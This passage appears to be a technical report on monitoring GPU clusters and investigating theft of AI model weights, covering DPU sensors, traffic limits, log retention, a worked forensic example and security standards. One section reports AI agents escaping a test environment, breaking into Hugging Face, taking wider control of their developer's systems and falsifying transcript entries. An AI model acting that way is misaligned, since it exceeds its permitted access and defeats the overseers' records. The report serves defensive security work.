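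| Hypervisor | Memory of virtual machines, their starts and stops, and traffic through virtual devices | Bare-metal nodes; traffic through hardware that the virtual machine controls directly | Virtual machines, and the provider's help if the company rents them |
| Management controller | Power, restarts, hardware faults and logins to the controller | Processes, files and users | A separate network, separate credentials and log forwarding |
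| Network flow records | Addresses, times and number of bytes | Files, programs and the contents of transfers | Collection at every exit from the cluster |

A hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, can read a virtual machine's memory from outside, but interpreting that memory requires knowing how the kernel inside arranges its data. Many GPU clusters run on bare metal for speed and have no hypervisor.

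A management controller's event log can show why a node went silent, but not whether somebody read a checkpoint. If the agent stopped at 02:10 and the controller recorded no restart, somebody should check the node. Controllers usually have room for only a short log, so the central service should copy it regularly.

Switches, routers or gateways produce flow records, which summarise each connection without storing its contents. Many of these devices examine only a sample of packets, but this is enough to measure a large transfer. Sending 2 TB takes about 1.3 billion packets of 1,500 bytes, so a switch that samples one in 1,000 would record about 1.3 million of them and could estimate the total to within a fraction of a percent. If several nodes share one public address, the company also needs the address-translation log to identify the node.

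### Network cards that inspect the host

A data processing unit (DPU) is a network card that contains a small computer. NVIDIA's BlueField-3, a common model, has 16 processor cores, 32 GB of memory and its own operating system, according to *SkimROOT* (2025). In one mode, all traffic on the card's link passes through this computer, which can inspect or change the traffic. In the other mode, traffic to and from the node can bypass the computer.

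NVIDIA's *DOCA Argus Service Guide* describes monitoring software that runs on the card. This Argus is a different product from the ARGUS tracing system for training jobs. It reads selected parts of the node's memory directly, without an agent on the node. It identifies the Linux kernel version, uses a matching map to find the kernel's lists of processes and files, and converts the raw data into events. It can link a process to its container and to the GPUs it uses.

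Argus needs a BlueField-3 or later card in DPU mode and a privileged container on the card. Argus also needs a map that matches the node's kernel, which it normally builds automatically. After a kernel update, the operator should check that Argus has found or built a map for the new kernel. NVIDIA's *DOCA Documentation v3.2.0* lists Hyper-V and VMware ESXi as supported, but according to the current Argus guide, NVIDIA has tested only KVM-based hypervisors.

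Two Argus settings affect how much evidence survives. Events stay on the card by default, until an administrator supplies the address of another system to send them to. Argus also scans memory at intervals the operator chooses, so a file that a program opens and closes between scans may leave no record. The dummy-file test should therefore last as long as a real checkpoint load.

The contents of file events also need checking. In an older version of NVIDIA's *DOCA Argus Service Guide*, the event for an opened file includes the process and a file number, but not the file's path. Events for files that a program maps into memory, as some model-loading software does, include the full path. The older version also describes messages that Argus sends when it reaches its limit on the number of processes or files it monitors. The central service should turn these messages into alerts, because Argus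 may be missing activity from then on.

Argus can read only what the node's kernel has in memory. If an intruder has altered the kernel's data, Argus's output may be wrong. The card also needs its own credentials, and the operator should block the node's administrators from logging in to the card. *SkimROOT* notes that BlueField-3 supports logins from the host.

NVIDIA's older guide calls Argus "zero-overhead", and Trend Micro, which sells an EDR product that runs on BlueField and uses Argus, promises "no CPU overhead". Neither gives measurements. The node's processors plausibly do almost no extra work, but Argus still reads the node's memory over the same internal connection that other devices use.

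Research on similar systems gives the claim some support. *BlueGuard* describes software that uses an older BlueField-2 card to inspect memory, and reports that it monitored tens of virtual machines without slowing the host. However, the card can become a bottleneck. In *Communication Offloading on SmartNIC DPUs* (2026), a memory-heavy program on a BlueField-3 slowed other work on the card by 17%. This is a reason to test carefully if the card also handles storage or network traffic for a training job, although the program was an artificial load and the figure is not an estimate for Argus. There seems to be no public independent test of Argus on a GPU workload.

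### Encrypted memory

Confidential computing could prevent outside inspection altogether. The processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory so that the hypervisor, the provider's staff and unauthorised devices cannot read it. This protects model weights on rented hardware, but a security sensor outside the virtual machine cannot find the list of processes or open files if it can read only encrypted data.

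The effect depends on the processor and on which memory the virtual machine shares with devices. A company that wants both protections should test them together before buying thousands of GPUs. If outside inspection fails, it can run a sensor inside the virtual machine and forward its records quickly. Storage logs, key-release logs and flow records do not require reading the node's memory.

### What GPU telemetry can show

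Tools such as NVIDIA's DCGM report each GPU's utilisation, memory use, power and temperature. These readings can reveal GPUs that are busy when the scheduler lists no job. A sudden rise in GPU memory use can also support other evidence that a program loaded a model.

GPU readings are much less useful for detecting theft. Copying weight files uses storage, the CPU and the network, so the GPUs may show no change. A thief who runs the model inside an approved job may produce the same readings as the job's owner.

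Automatic detection of unusual readings is also unreliable. Xu and colleagues made several processes compete for the same GPUs and tried to detect this from memory, utilisation and temperature data. Their method was correct 65% of the time and found about 60% of the anomalies. Their full data set had about five normal samples for every abnormal one. If this test had the same mix, labelling everything normal would have been correct 83% of the time but found no anomalies. They were looking for faults and did not test theft or other misuse.

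An agent on the node usually collects these readings, so an intruder with root could alter them as well. Power readings from the management controller are a useful independent check.

### Watching outbound traffic

Stolen weights still have to leave the cluster, and the node does not control records kept at the cluster's boundary. The table shows how long a 2 TB transfer takes at different rates and compares each rate with the outbound traffic of a hypothetical cluster that normally sends 20 gigabits per second.

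| Transfer rate | Time to send 2 TB | Increase in total traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s | 27 minutes | 50% |
| 1 Gbit/s | 4.4 hours | 5% |
| 100 Mbit/s | 1.9 days | 0.5% |
| 10 Mbit/s | 18.5 days | 0.05% |

If the cluster's traffic often rises or falls by 3 gigabits a second, an alarm on total traffic would catch only the fastest transfer, because the others would be within normal variation.

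Narrower measurements help a lot. A node that serves a model normally sends its answers to a gateway and may have no reason to contact outside addresses, so even 10 megabits a second of outside traffic from it would be unusual. The company should also add up traffic for each node and destination over long periods, since a 30-day total would include the full 2 TB at every rate in the table. Argus may help link a transfer to a program, because NVIDIA's older guide lists byte counts for individual TCP connections and an alert for connections that send too much data.

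Legitimate copying of the weights makes theft harder to detect. A company may send checkpoints to another data centre or a backup service every day, and a theft along the same route would look similar. The list of approved jobs should therefore include each planned transfer, with its destination and expected size, just as it includes planned reads from storage.

Because model weights are large, limiting outbound traffic makes them harder to steal unnoticed. Anthropic announced "preliminary" limits in 2025, when it strengthened security for its Claude Opus 4 model. These limits restrict the flow of data out of the environments that hold the weights, and security systems can block a suspicious transfer. The company aims to lower the limits over time until stealing the weights before anyone notices becomes very difficult, even for an intruder who has compromised much of its systems. It has not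 published the specific limits.

Anthropic also found that setting the limits forced it to work out where its data was going, which improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks. It says it may eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection. Its account describes the design and early benefits but reports no test of how quickly the controls would detect a theft.

The more spare capacity a service needs, the more room a limit leaves for theft. Suppose a service sends 10 million answers a day at 4 kilobytes each, or 40 GB. To handle busy periods, the company sets the limit at five times the average, or 200 GB a day. The unused 160 GB is enough to send 2 TB in 12.5 days. If the company also keeps an 805 GB version of the model for serving, sending that version would take about five days. The limit should therefore reflect the smallest copy worth stealing, and analysts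 need to investigate unusual traffic well before that copy could be sent.

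## Investigating whether weights were read after a compromise

After an intrusion, the owner of the model weights has to work out from the surviving records whether the intruder read the weights. The answer can differ between models, so investigators should reach a separate conclusion for each one.

"Access shown" means that a trustworthy record shows a read of the weights by an account or node the intruder controlled at the time, and that no legitimate job explains the read. "Access excluded" means that the intruder had no route to the weights, or that reliable logs covered every route for the whole intrusion and contain no unexplained read. In all other cases, the verdict is "access undetermined". Whether the weights then left the cluster is a separate finding, because an intruder can read a file without sending it anywhere.

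Companies will be tempted to report an undetermined case as "no evidence of access". That phrase is as true of a cluster with no logs as of one with excellent logs and no theft.

### One intrusion, two clusters

Suppose a company has four models, and an intruder logs in to its cluster on 1 March with a researcher's stolen credentials. The intruder gains root on node 214 on 12 May. On 30 May, 90 days after the first login, the researcher notices a session from an unfamiliar place and reports it.

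| Model | Size | Where the weights are |
|---|---|---|
| Orion | 2 TB | On a parallel file system that every node mounts |
| Lyra | 800 GB | In an object store, with copies on some nodes' local disks, including node 214's |
| Corvus | 800 GB | In the same object store, with no local copies |
| Vega | 2 TB | On a separate cluster with its own storage and accounts |

Suppose the same intrusion happens in two versions of the cluster. Cluster A has agents only on its login nodes and keeps their records for 30 days, along with a year of Slurm job records. Cluster B has the same job records and login agents, plus sensors on the GPU nodes, storage logs and network flow records. It keeps all its security logs for 180 days on a service where the cluster's administrators can't edit them.

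### Preserving memory and logs

*Computer Security forensics* (Brillault, 2017) warns computing sites against reinstalling a compromised machine before investigating. Without an investigation, the site won't know when the compromise happened, so its last backup may already contain the intruder's changes, and the weakness that let the intruder in may still be open. On a GPU node, reinstalling also destroys any file-access records that weren't copied off the machine. Reinstalling takes only minutes, though, so an operator with idle GPUs will want to do it at once.

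The most urgent task is to suspend the automatic deletion of old logs, including those of the storage system, the key service and the machine-learning tools. On 30 May, cluster A's login records go back to 30 April. If the company takes ten days to suspend deletion, the records will go back only to 10 May.

The affected nodes should stay switched on, because a restart erases the running programs, open files and connections in their memory. If the scheduler restarts nodes after each job, the operator has to prevent that before the current job ends. Disconnecting a node from the network stops any transfer in progress, but its sensor may still have records to send, so it makes sense to leave its connection to the log service open.

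Investigators should bring their own tools, since an intruder with root may have altered the ones on the node. In guidance for sites in EGI, a European research-computing federation, Grenier recommends that before an incident, sites prepare a USB key with forensic tools and decide who may take systems down and who will coordinate the response.

A GPU node can have 2 TB of ordinary memory, so copying the memory of 60 such nodes over one shared 10-gigabit link would take more than a day. The team can instead capture full memory from the few nodes with signs of root access, and only lists of processes, files and connections from the rest. A memory image from a node that serves a model may well contain the weights, so it needs the same protection as a checkpoint.

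In the example, node 214 has restarted several times since 12 May, so its memory no longer contains anything from that night. Cluster A has therefore lost the node's evidence, but Cluster B's sensor had already sent its records elsewhere.

### Establishing the period and what the intruder held

The intrusion ends when the company cuts off the last account or node the intruder held, which may be some time after the discovery. The beginning is harder to establish because records of the earliest activity may not have survived. In cluster A, the first suspicious login dates from 30 April, the first day in the log, so the intrusion probably began earlier. The job records go back further, and the researcher finds an unfamiliar job from 3 March in them, so the intruder was active by then. Cluster B still has records of the 1 March login and of months of earlier logins from the researcher's usual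 addresses.

If no record shows when the compromise began, investigators should start the period at the last date they have good reason to think the system was clean, such as the date of a full rebuild from trusted images.

The list of accounts and nodes usually grows during the investigation. Each node on the list may have held credentials for other accounts, and each of those accounts may have reached other nodes, so the team has to repeat the search until it finds nothing new. In both clusters, the job records contain 41 jobs that the researcher doesn't recognise, on 60 nodes. Cluster A has no record of whether the intruder gained root on any of those nodes. In some configurations, root on one node can amount to root on the whole cluster, so cluster A's investigators have to treat every node as possibly compromised. In cluster B, a sensor recorded the change to root on node 214 at 02:05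 on 12 May. The storage log then shows requests from that node by a service account whose credential was on it, so the team adds that account to the list.

For each entry, the team lists the weights that the account or node could read at the time, including backups and cached copies. Permissions may have changed since then, so this step needs a history of the cluster's configuration.

The intruder could reach Orion, Lyra and Corvus in both clusters, but not Vega. Both teams can rule out access to Vega without file-read logs if the configuration history confirms that its storage was separate for all 90 days and Vega's own login records contain none of the intruder's accounts. For a company that can't yet install sensors everywhere, separate storage may be the cheapest way to get a definite answer about whether its best model was accessed.

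### Looking for reads, copies and transfers

Cluster B's storage log shows that node 214 opened all 500 of Orion's files between 02:10 and 02:41 on 12 May. No approved job explains this, and neither the researcher nor the team that owns the service account was working on Orion, so the verdict is "access shown".

Every read of Corvus from the object store matches an approved job, and no other copy was within the attacker's reach, so access to Corvus is excluded. The object store's log contains no unexplained reads of Lyra either, but node 214 had its own copy. Only the node's sensor could have recorded a read of that copy, and it sent no data between 02:50 and 03:30. Access to Lyra is therefore undetermined, even though the cluster is well monitored.

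Investigators should also look for new copies of the weights inside the cluster, because an intruder may gather files in one place before sending them out. Comparing checksums finds exact copies but misses any that were compressed, split or resharded, so investigators should also search for large new files that no job accounts for.

Cluster B's flow records show that node 214 sent 2.1 TB to one outside address over about two days. That is close to the size of Orion, and the transfer began soon after the reads, so Orion very probably left the cluster. Orion and Lyra total 2.8 TB, so complete copies of both can't have left by this route unless the intruder compressed them. The flow records can't rule out that the transfer contained Lyra and part of Orion.

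Cluster A has no flow records. Its network provider may have monthly totals, but 2 TB would be indistinguishable from the normal variation in a busy cluster's traffic.

| Question | Cluster A | Cluster B |
|---|---|---|
| When did the intrusion begin? | By 3 March | 1 March |
| Which accounts did the intruder hold? | The researcher's; others unknown | The researcher's and a service account |
| Which nodes? | Jobs on 60; root access unknown | Jobs on 60; root on node 214 |
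| Was Orion read? | Undetermined | Shown |
| Was Lyra read? | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| Was Corvus read? | Undetermined | Excluded |
| Was Vega read? | Excluded | Excluded |
| Did weights leave the cluster? | Unknown | Very probably Orion |

The company can use Cluster A's records to identify which passwords to reset and which jobs the intruder submitted. The records don't cover file access, so the company has to assume that it may have lost three models.

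### When a missing record means something

Neither cluster has a suspicious record for Corvus, but this rules out access only in cluster B. In cluster A, a read would almost never have left a record, so the lack of one is weak evidence that no one read the weights.

Suppose that, before checking the logs, the investigators put the chance that the intruder read Corvus at 30%. Out of 1,000 intrusions like this one, 300 would include a read and 700 would not. If logging would catch 90% of reads, 30 of the 300 would leave no record, so an empty log would lower the chance of a read to 30 in 730, or about 4%. If logging would catch only 10% of reads, 270 would leave no record, and an empty log would lower the chance only slightly, from 30% to 270 in 970, or about 28%.

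If the chance of access is *p* before the search and the chance that logging would catch it is *d*, the chance of access after finding no record is *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*).

| Chance that logging would catch a read | Chance of access if it was 30% before | Chance of access if it was 70% before |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28% | 68% |
| 50% | 18% | 54% |
| 90% | 4% | 19% |
| 99% | 0.4% | 2% |

The starting figure is a judgement about what the intruder wanted and could reach, and reasonable people will disagree about it. Showing the result for a low and a high value is more honest than defending one number. The disagreement matters less when the logs are good, as the last row shows.

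Before the search, the company should also decide how low the probability that the weights were read must be for it to rule out access. If that probability starts at 30% and the search finds no evidence of a read, lowering it to 5% requires logs in which about 88% of reads would be detectable, and lowering it to 1% requires almost 98%.

The chance of catching a read has to refer to the whole theft, not a single file. Orion has 500 files, so a sensor that lost half its events at random would still almost certainly record some of the opens, whereas a node without a sensor would record none. Random losses therefore matter much less here than missing sensors, wrong settings and expired logs, which hide all the reads at once. For the same reason, a second log adds less if one failure can hide the reads from both. If a storage log would catch 90% of thefts and node sensors 60%, together they would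 miss 4% if they failed independently, but more if both sent their records to a central service that deletes everything after a month.

In cluster B, node 214's sensor stopped within an hour of the intruder gaining root. If a sensor stops by accident twice a month, the chance of that happening in a particular hour is about 0.3%. Even if only half of all intruders would stop the sensor, the silence is about 180 times more likely with an intruder who tampers than with one who doesn't. This is strong evidence of tampering, but it doesn't show whether the intruder opened Lyra's files during those 40 minutes.

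### Retention and dwell time

If cluster B had kept its logs for only 30 days, they would not have covered the first 60 days of the 90-day intrusion. If the intruder was equally likely to read the weights on any day, logs that catch 90% of reads within the retention period would catch only 30% of reads overall. Finding no record would then lower the chance of access from 30% to only 23%. The record of Orion's files from 12 May would still have been available when the intrusion was discovered on 30 May, but it would have been deleted by the middle of June.

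Log retention periods are therefore best judged against dwell time, the time between an intruder's entry and discovery. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports a median dwell time of 14 days for the intrusions that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated in 2025, up from 11 days the year before. The median was 122 days for espionage and for cases involving North Korean IT workers. Intruders who used BRICKSTORM, malware for network appliances, went unnoticed for nearly 400 days. Organisations first found signs of the intrusion themselves in 52% of cases.

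A thief who wants model weights probably behaves more like a spy than like a criminal gang that demands a ransom within days, so the espionage median of 122 days is a better guide than 14 days. Logs kept for 90 days would miss the first month of a 122-day intrusion and more than three-quarters of a 400-day one. Even 122 days of logs would be too few for the half of espionage cases that lasted longer than the median. Kutscher advises keeping logs well beyond 90 days. Logs of weight-file reads take up so little space that cost is a weak objection to keeping them that long.

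Mandiant (2026) links the increase in the median to intruders on "edge" devices, such as routers and VPN gateways, that usually lack standard telemetry. Kutscher adds that these devices have little storage and can't run ordinary security tools, so investigators have few traces to confirm an intruder's presence. A diskless GPU node without an agent also leaves investigators few traces.

GPU nodes differ from edge devices in other ways. They sit behind login nodes instead of facing the internet. BRICKSTORM also survives restarts, but a diskless node starts from a fresh image each time, so a long-term intruder would probably need a foothold somewhere else, such as the management zone. The 400-day figure shows how long intruders can go undetected on machines without sensors, but it isn't an estimate for GPU nodes, for which there seems to be no public dwell-time figure. All such statistics also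 leave out undiscovered intrusions.

### Stating the conclusion

A verdict is useful to others only if it states the period and routes it covers, the records it relies on and how much doubt remains. For Corvus in cluster B, the company could write that it has ruled out access between 1 March and 30 May because the object store logs every read, the log is complete for that period and the attacker could not reach any other copy. If tests suggest that the log would catch 99% of reads, the company can add that the remaining chance of access is below 1%, assuming the chance was 30% before it checked the log. For Lyra, it should disclose the 40 minutes missing from the records. If a legal deadline forces a company to report before it has finished investigating, the report should list the logs it has not yet examined.

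Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) shows how much wording matters. Hugging Face published it on 16 July, days after discovering an intrusion that OpenAI later traced to its own AI agents. Hugging Face reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials, which corresponds to "access shown". It had not finished assessing whether the intruders had reached customer data, so that question was undetermined. It had verified that its container images and published packages were clean, but for public models it reported only "no evidence of tampering", so a reader can't tell how thoroughly anyone had checked them.

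### European supercomputers in 2020

The best-documented intrusions into large research clusters affected many European centres. *Extending an Open-Source Federated Identity Management System for Enhanced HPC Security* (Buchmüller, 2020) dates the break-ins to between November 2019 and March 2020. They became known in mid-May 2020, according to KIT (2020), a German university whose two supercomputers were affected. By then, the intruders had been inside some centres for about six weeks and others for as long as six months. Ninety days of logs would have gone back only to mid-February, too late to cover the earliest break-ins.

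*An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers* (Davenport, 2026) describes the response at the University of Bath, which Davenport led. News of the attack spread mostly by word of mouth. It reached ARCHER, Britain's national supercomputer service, from the research centre at Jülich through the German and then the British office of ARCHER's vendor. Bath heard from other British centres. On the evening of 12 May, Bath's administrator saw no sign that anyone had gained root access, but by the following afternoon believed the machine was compromised, and Bath took it offline.

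That reversal within a day shows that an early search can exclude little. Another centre had found a program that probably manipulated log files. Cado Security's *Recent Attacks Against Supercomputers* (2020) reports that a program from the victims' machines removed the intruder's traces from several logs. A clean log on one of these machines was therefore weak evidence that no intruder had been there, unless the machine had already sent a copy of the log elsewhere.

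On 19 May Davenport told the university's management that there was "no evidence (either way)" about whether the intruders had taken anything. This is a good model for an undetermined verdict because it doesn't imply that nothing was taken. Bath treated 3 to 15 May as the affected period and made everyone who had used the machine in that time change their password. It returned the machine to service on 22 May without knowing how the intruders had gained root, and Davenport writes that the university community still didn't know in 2026. A rule against keeping sensitive data on the machine limited the possible damage, but an AI company can't adopt that rule on the nodes that run its best models.

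The Leibniz Supercomputing Centre (LRZ) near Munich had somewhat more information. In LRZ's *Supercomputers offline across Europe* (2020), the centre's director, Dieter Kranzlmüller, said it could neither confirm nor exclude the theories about the intruders' motives. He added that staff would notice at once if power consumption jumped or large amounts of data left unannounced. Such monitoring is fairly good evidence against cryptocurrency mining and fast bulk copying, but much weaker evidence against a slow transfer, and it can't show which files the intruders opened.

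*Assessing Risk in High Performance Computing Attacks*, by Leal, Wright-Hamor and colleagues, examined six publicly documented attacks on government-funded supercomputers. It found that the attacks began at the login nodes and that one intruder stayed undetected for six months. Login records are therefore a sensible place to look for the start of an intrusion, but six cases are a small sample, and one dates from the 1980s.

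### ShadowRay

In the first ShadowRay campaign, intruders took over AI clusters running Ray that their owners had left open to the internet. The campaign had gone on for about seven months when the security company Oligo reported it in March 2024. The intruders mined cryptocurrency on some of the machines, and some clusters also gave them access to credentials and models. In November 2025 Oligo described a second campaign, which used hijacked clusters to mine cryptocurrency and attack others.

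An outside company made both campaigns public. Mining also keeps the hardware busy, so owners are more likely to notice it than the copying of a model. The known victims may therefore over-represent clusters where the intruders wanted computing power.

Ray's logs, if they survived on the nodes, could help an owner confirm that unfamiliar jobs had run, but not which files those jobs had opened. If the jobs could have reached the weights and the storage system kept no log of reads, it remains undetermined whether the weights were read. Even a read log would cover only about a seventh of a seven-month intrusion if it kept 30 days of records.

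### OpenAI's agents in July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. Agents running those models escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI describes in a technical report how it noticed. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual network activity. Staff traced it to the test but advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, after a server that supplied software packages to the agents had failed, a second alert led staff to discover that somebody had taken administrator control of it. They took the server offline and preserved its storage. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Another alert came on 19 July, and OpenAI connected the two incidents the next day.

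Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists the June alert as one of several warnings that OpenAI missed. The sensor had worked, but the people who read the alert misjudged it. A later investigation is less vulnerable to this kind of mistake because the record still exists and investigators can reread it.

Files preserved by OpenAI and records held by Hugging Face established who was responsible. OpenAI had preserved files from an outside account where the agents stored material, and staff found Hugging Face credentials among them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials during its own investigation, and its records also contained the name of OpenAI's package server. Matching records from two separate organisations are far more convincing than a single log. OpenAI also reinstalled the worker nodes that it knew the agents had compromised.

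METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the records in more detail. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research examined them over six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from an improvised message board, which contained more than 70,000 messages and files. Few investigators will have such material, because human intruders don't leave transcripts. The agreement with OpenAI excluded the extent of the security compromise, so the report has no conclusion about what the agents could have read inside OpenAI.

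Even these records had gaps. The transcripts did not record when each action happened, so METR reconstructed approximate times and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. Resetting the agents' containers had erased records of some activity, much as restarting a diskless node erases its local log. Agents had also falsified some entries in about 7% of the transcripts. The falsifications METR found were small, obvious tests, but it might have missed more skilful ones. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained wider control of its systems, so METR could not completely rule out that the agents had altered it.

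METR also had far too much text for people to read, so it used AI agents for most of the analysis. The agents made mistakes, and one left a large amount of data out of a draft chart before anyone noticed. Hugging Face used AI to analyse more than 17,000 events in hours instead of days. Commercial models had refused the work because the logs contained real attack commands, so Hugging Face ran an open-weight model on its own machines, which also kept the credentials in the logs inside the company. A company that plans to do the same should test its model in advance and have people check the original records behind any finding about weights.

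METR's check for completeness would also work on a GPU cluster. METR picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. It concluded that the agents in its data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. Because many transcripts were incomplete, it estimated that its data covered slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

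A company could pick 100 reads of weight files at random from its storage log and check whether the node sensors recorded each one. If they recorded 92, the sensors probably record between 85% and 96% of such reads, and the company can use that range in the calculation for missing records. The estimate applies to nodes that were working normally, not to a node where the intruder had root.

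## Judging whether monitoring is adequate for the weights at stake

If a company learns that its logs were inadequate only during an investigation, it is too late to improve them. The company can judge its monitoring beforehand by comparing it with published standards and then testing whether it works. The standards generally recommend logging access to weights, but they barely cover sensors on GPU nodes and don't specify how much monitoring is enough.

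### What RAND asks for at each level

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. The report drew on interviews with about 30 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Monitoring it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | A log of access to the weights or the storage that holds them |
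| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Uneditable records of all sensitive interactions; control of, or regular searches for, copies of the weights |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Manual review of a sample of interactions; automatic anomaly detection; frequent checks for compromise; decoys |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state groups | Hardware protection for the logs; anomaly alerts based on them; time-buffered review |
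| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | No further monitoring measures |

SL1, the lowest level, requires a log of access to the weights that includes "which account accessed them and when", though RAND's shorter list of 19 measures leaves this logging out. A company that has turned off read logging on its storage and has no other record of access doesn't meet SL1, however advanced its other controls are. At SL2, "All sensitive interactions are recorded and stored in a write-but-no-edit system." Sensitive interactions include direct access to the weights and to any code that can reach them.

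The requirements for endpoint sensors are looser. RAND gives antivirus software as an example at SL1, and at SL2 it suggests tools that combine data from endpoints and other sources. The monitoring measures up to SL3 don't specify what share of nodes needs a working sensor, how long to keep logs or how quickly an alert should arrive. The invented company, with working sensors on 40% of the nodes that can read its best model, could argue that it complies with them.

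SL3 makes monitoring easier because even authorised users may not read the weight files directly. A record of a researcher opening one is therefore evidence of a violation, whereas at SL2 an analyst has to work out whether the researcher had a good reason. At SL3, users work through functions that the security team has reviewed, in an environment that limits output, or on an isolated network. In one of RAND's examples, up to 50 researchers can each take out 1 GB a month, so extracting an 805 GB model would take one researcher 67 years, or 50 working together 16 months.

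Many AI companies would find this hard to adopt because popular debugging and interpretability tools need full access to the weights. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, but disagreed about some details of SL3 and much more about SL4 and SL5. Many also doubted that decoys work. RAND says the levels are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so a company's claim to meet SL3 is its own judgement unless someone has tested it.

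### The draft SL5 Standard

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues turn the highest level, SL5, into more specific requirements. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project whose goal is for AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Version 0.1, from March 2026, is a preliminary draft. It covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and hardware, and adds them to NIST's general catalogue of security controls.

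The draft has no section on audit logs, probably because a company can turn on logging relatively quickly and because the complete standard will build on existing government requirements for classified systems. It contains one logging requirement for the processors that run the model: "Organizations implement continuous attestation verification with tamper-evident logging." Attestation is cryptographic proof that a processor is running approved software. This log would help reveal a modified system, but it wouldn't show who read a checkpoint.

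The main protection against theft is a physical limit on the data that can leave a "Weight Enclave", an isolated network containing the weights and the systems that use them. Thiergart and colleagues want the limit to prevent theft "even if attempts go undetected". This assumes that the model is much larger than the outputs the company needs to send out, and their draft does not specify the limit. They also call for monitoring outbound traffic and having staff regularly test whether data can get out.

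Inside an enclave, only approved and signed code may run, and interactive coding is forbidden. Because experimental code runs elsewhere, the enclave avoids the problem that makes lists of permitted software impractical on research nodes. These rules also mean that a company can't reach SL5 just by adding sensors to an ordinary research cluster.

### Why NIST's two guides differ

In NIST's July 2026 draft on AI data centres, Guo and Tomlinson recommend much more logging than NIST's supercomputing guidance does. They want automated, real-time logging "at every data touchpoint" and suggest using model access history to detect anomalies. They also warn that AI accelerators and their drivers often lack sufficient monitoring. But their recommendations are general, have no numbered controls, and don't specify which events a GPU node should record.

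The draft is voluntary for private companies, and NIST took comments until 25 September. In *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), the law firm Wiley Rein says the final version may be included in government contracts, as earlier NIST guides have been. Companies that sell to the government therefore have a reason to prepare before the text is final.

By contrast, the draft of NIST's *High-Performance Computing Security Overlay* (2025) ranks storage and compute nodes last for logging, partly because duplicate events can slow the system. Delinea, which sells access-control software, reads the guidance similarly and gives critical logs in the management zone as its example of a priority. The final overlay (2026) calls high performance "a fundamental requirement of the system".

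Tighter performance limits could explain the low priority of compute nodes, but they are a weaker explanation for storage, where logging each file open takes almost nothing from the GPUs. The type of asset at stake is a better explanation. Many scientific centres hold data they intend to publish, and an intruder who steals computing time leaves unfamiliar jobs in the scheduler's records. Someone who copies model weights gets the whole asset and may leave no trace except the file read. The expected attacker also matters, because the overlay starts from NIST's "moderate" controls, while a company with a leading model has to consider foreign intelligence services.

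Supercomputing practice also varies more than the ranking suggests. In slides for a 2025 workshop, the security contractor ShorePoint lists two eBPF tools for detailed host events.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, a gap analysis published on 25 February 2026, concludes that the most widely used security standards were not designed for AI training. They don't define weights and checkpoints as critical data, and there is no common vocabulary for events such as weight theft. The analysis recommends treating checkpoint storage as a high-privilege system and writing a response plan for weight theft. It suggests starting with NIST's "high" set of controls, which is stricter than the set used in the supercomputing overlay.

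The Foundation for American Innovation also warns that monitoring methods from office IT may be infeasible at the data rates of an AI cluster. This concern is convincing for inspecting all traffic between GPUs, but much less so for logging reads of weight files, which produce few records.

Control AU-2 in NIST's general catalogue, reproduced in STIGViewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, provides a useful criterion. It requires an organisation to explain why the events it logs are "adequate to support after-the-fact investigations of incidents". For a company that owns model weights, the obvious question to investigate is whether an intruder read them. The company would struggle to justify its logging as adequate if neither the nodes nor the storage system records reads.

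### What laboratories have published

The leading laboratories publish security commitments but few results. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends RAND's security levels for particular capabilities, with higher levels for models that could automate AI research. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework includes continuous monitoring of security logs among its controls for highly capable models. Anthropic has described its limits on outbound traffic in more detail, but without figures. None of these sources gives the share of GPU nodes that would record a read of the weights, or how long an analyst would take to notice one.

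In May 2025 Lisa Thiergart, who leads the SL5 Task Force, estimated that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. Her estimate is informed but 18 months old, and it doesn't rate individual companies. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, an undated page from the project's host organisation, says only that current best practice doesn't reach SL5. There seems to be no newer public assessment that places each laboratory on the scale.

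Even an accurate rating would be of little use for judging GPU nodes, because a company can have excellent login security and keep no file-access records. An insurer or government customer should ask for test results for the nodes that can read the model it cares about.

### When a company must report access to weights

California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Unauthorised access to weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. In the earlier example of cluster B, the company could establish that an intruder had read Orion and very probably copied it, but this provision would not require a report if nobody had been hurt. The law does require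 large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights, so a theft could still show that a developer had broken a public commitment.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered theft of weights and unauthorised access to them, even without an injury, if the event provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The deadline began when the developer learned of the incident or had enough facts to reasonably believe that one had occurred. The governor signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing amendments that brought it closer to California's law, so companies should not rely on the June wording. They should also check how Illinois's SB 315 defines an incident, because a theft may not be reportable if the definition includes a phrase such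 as "results in death or bodily injury".

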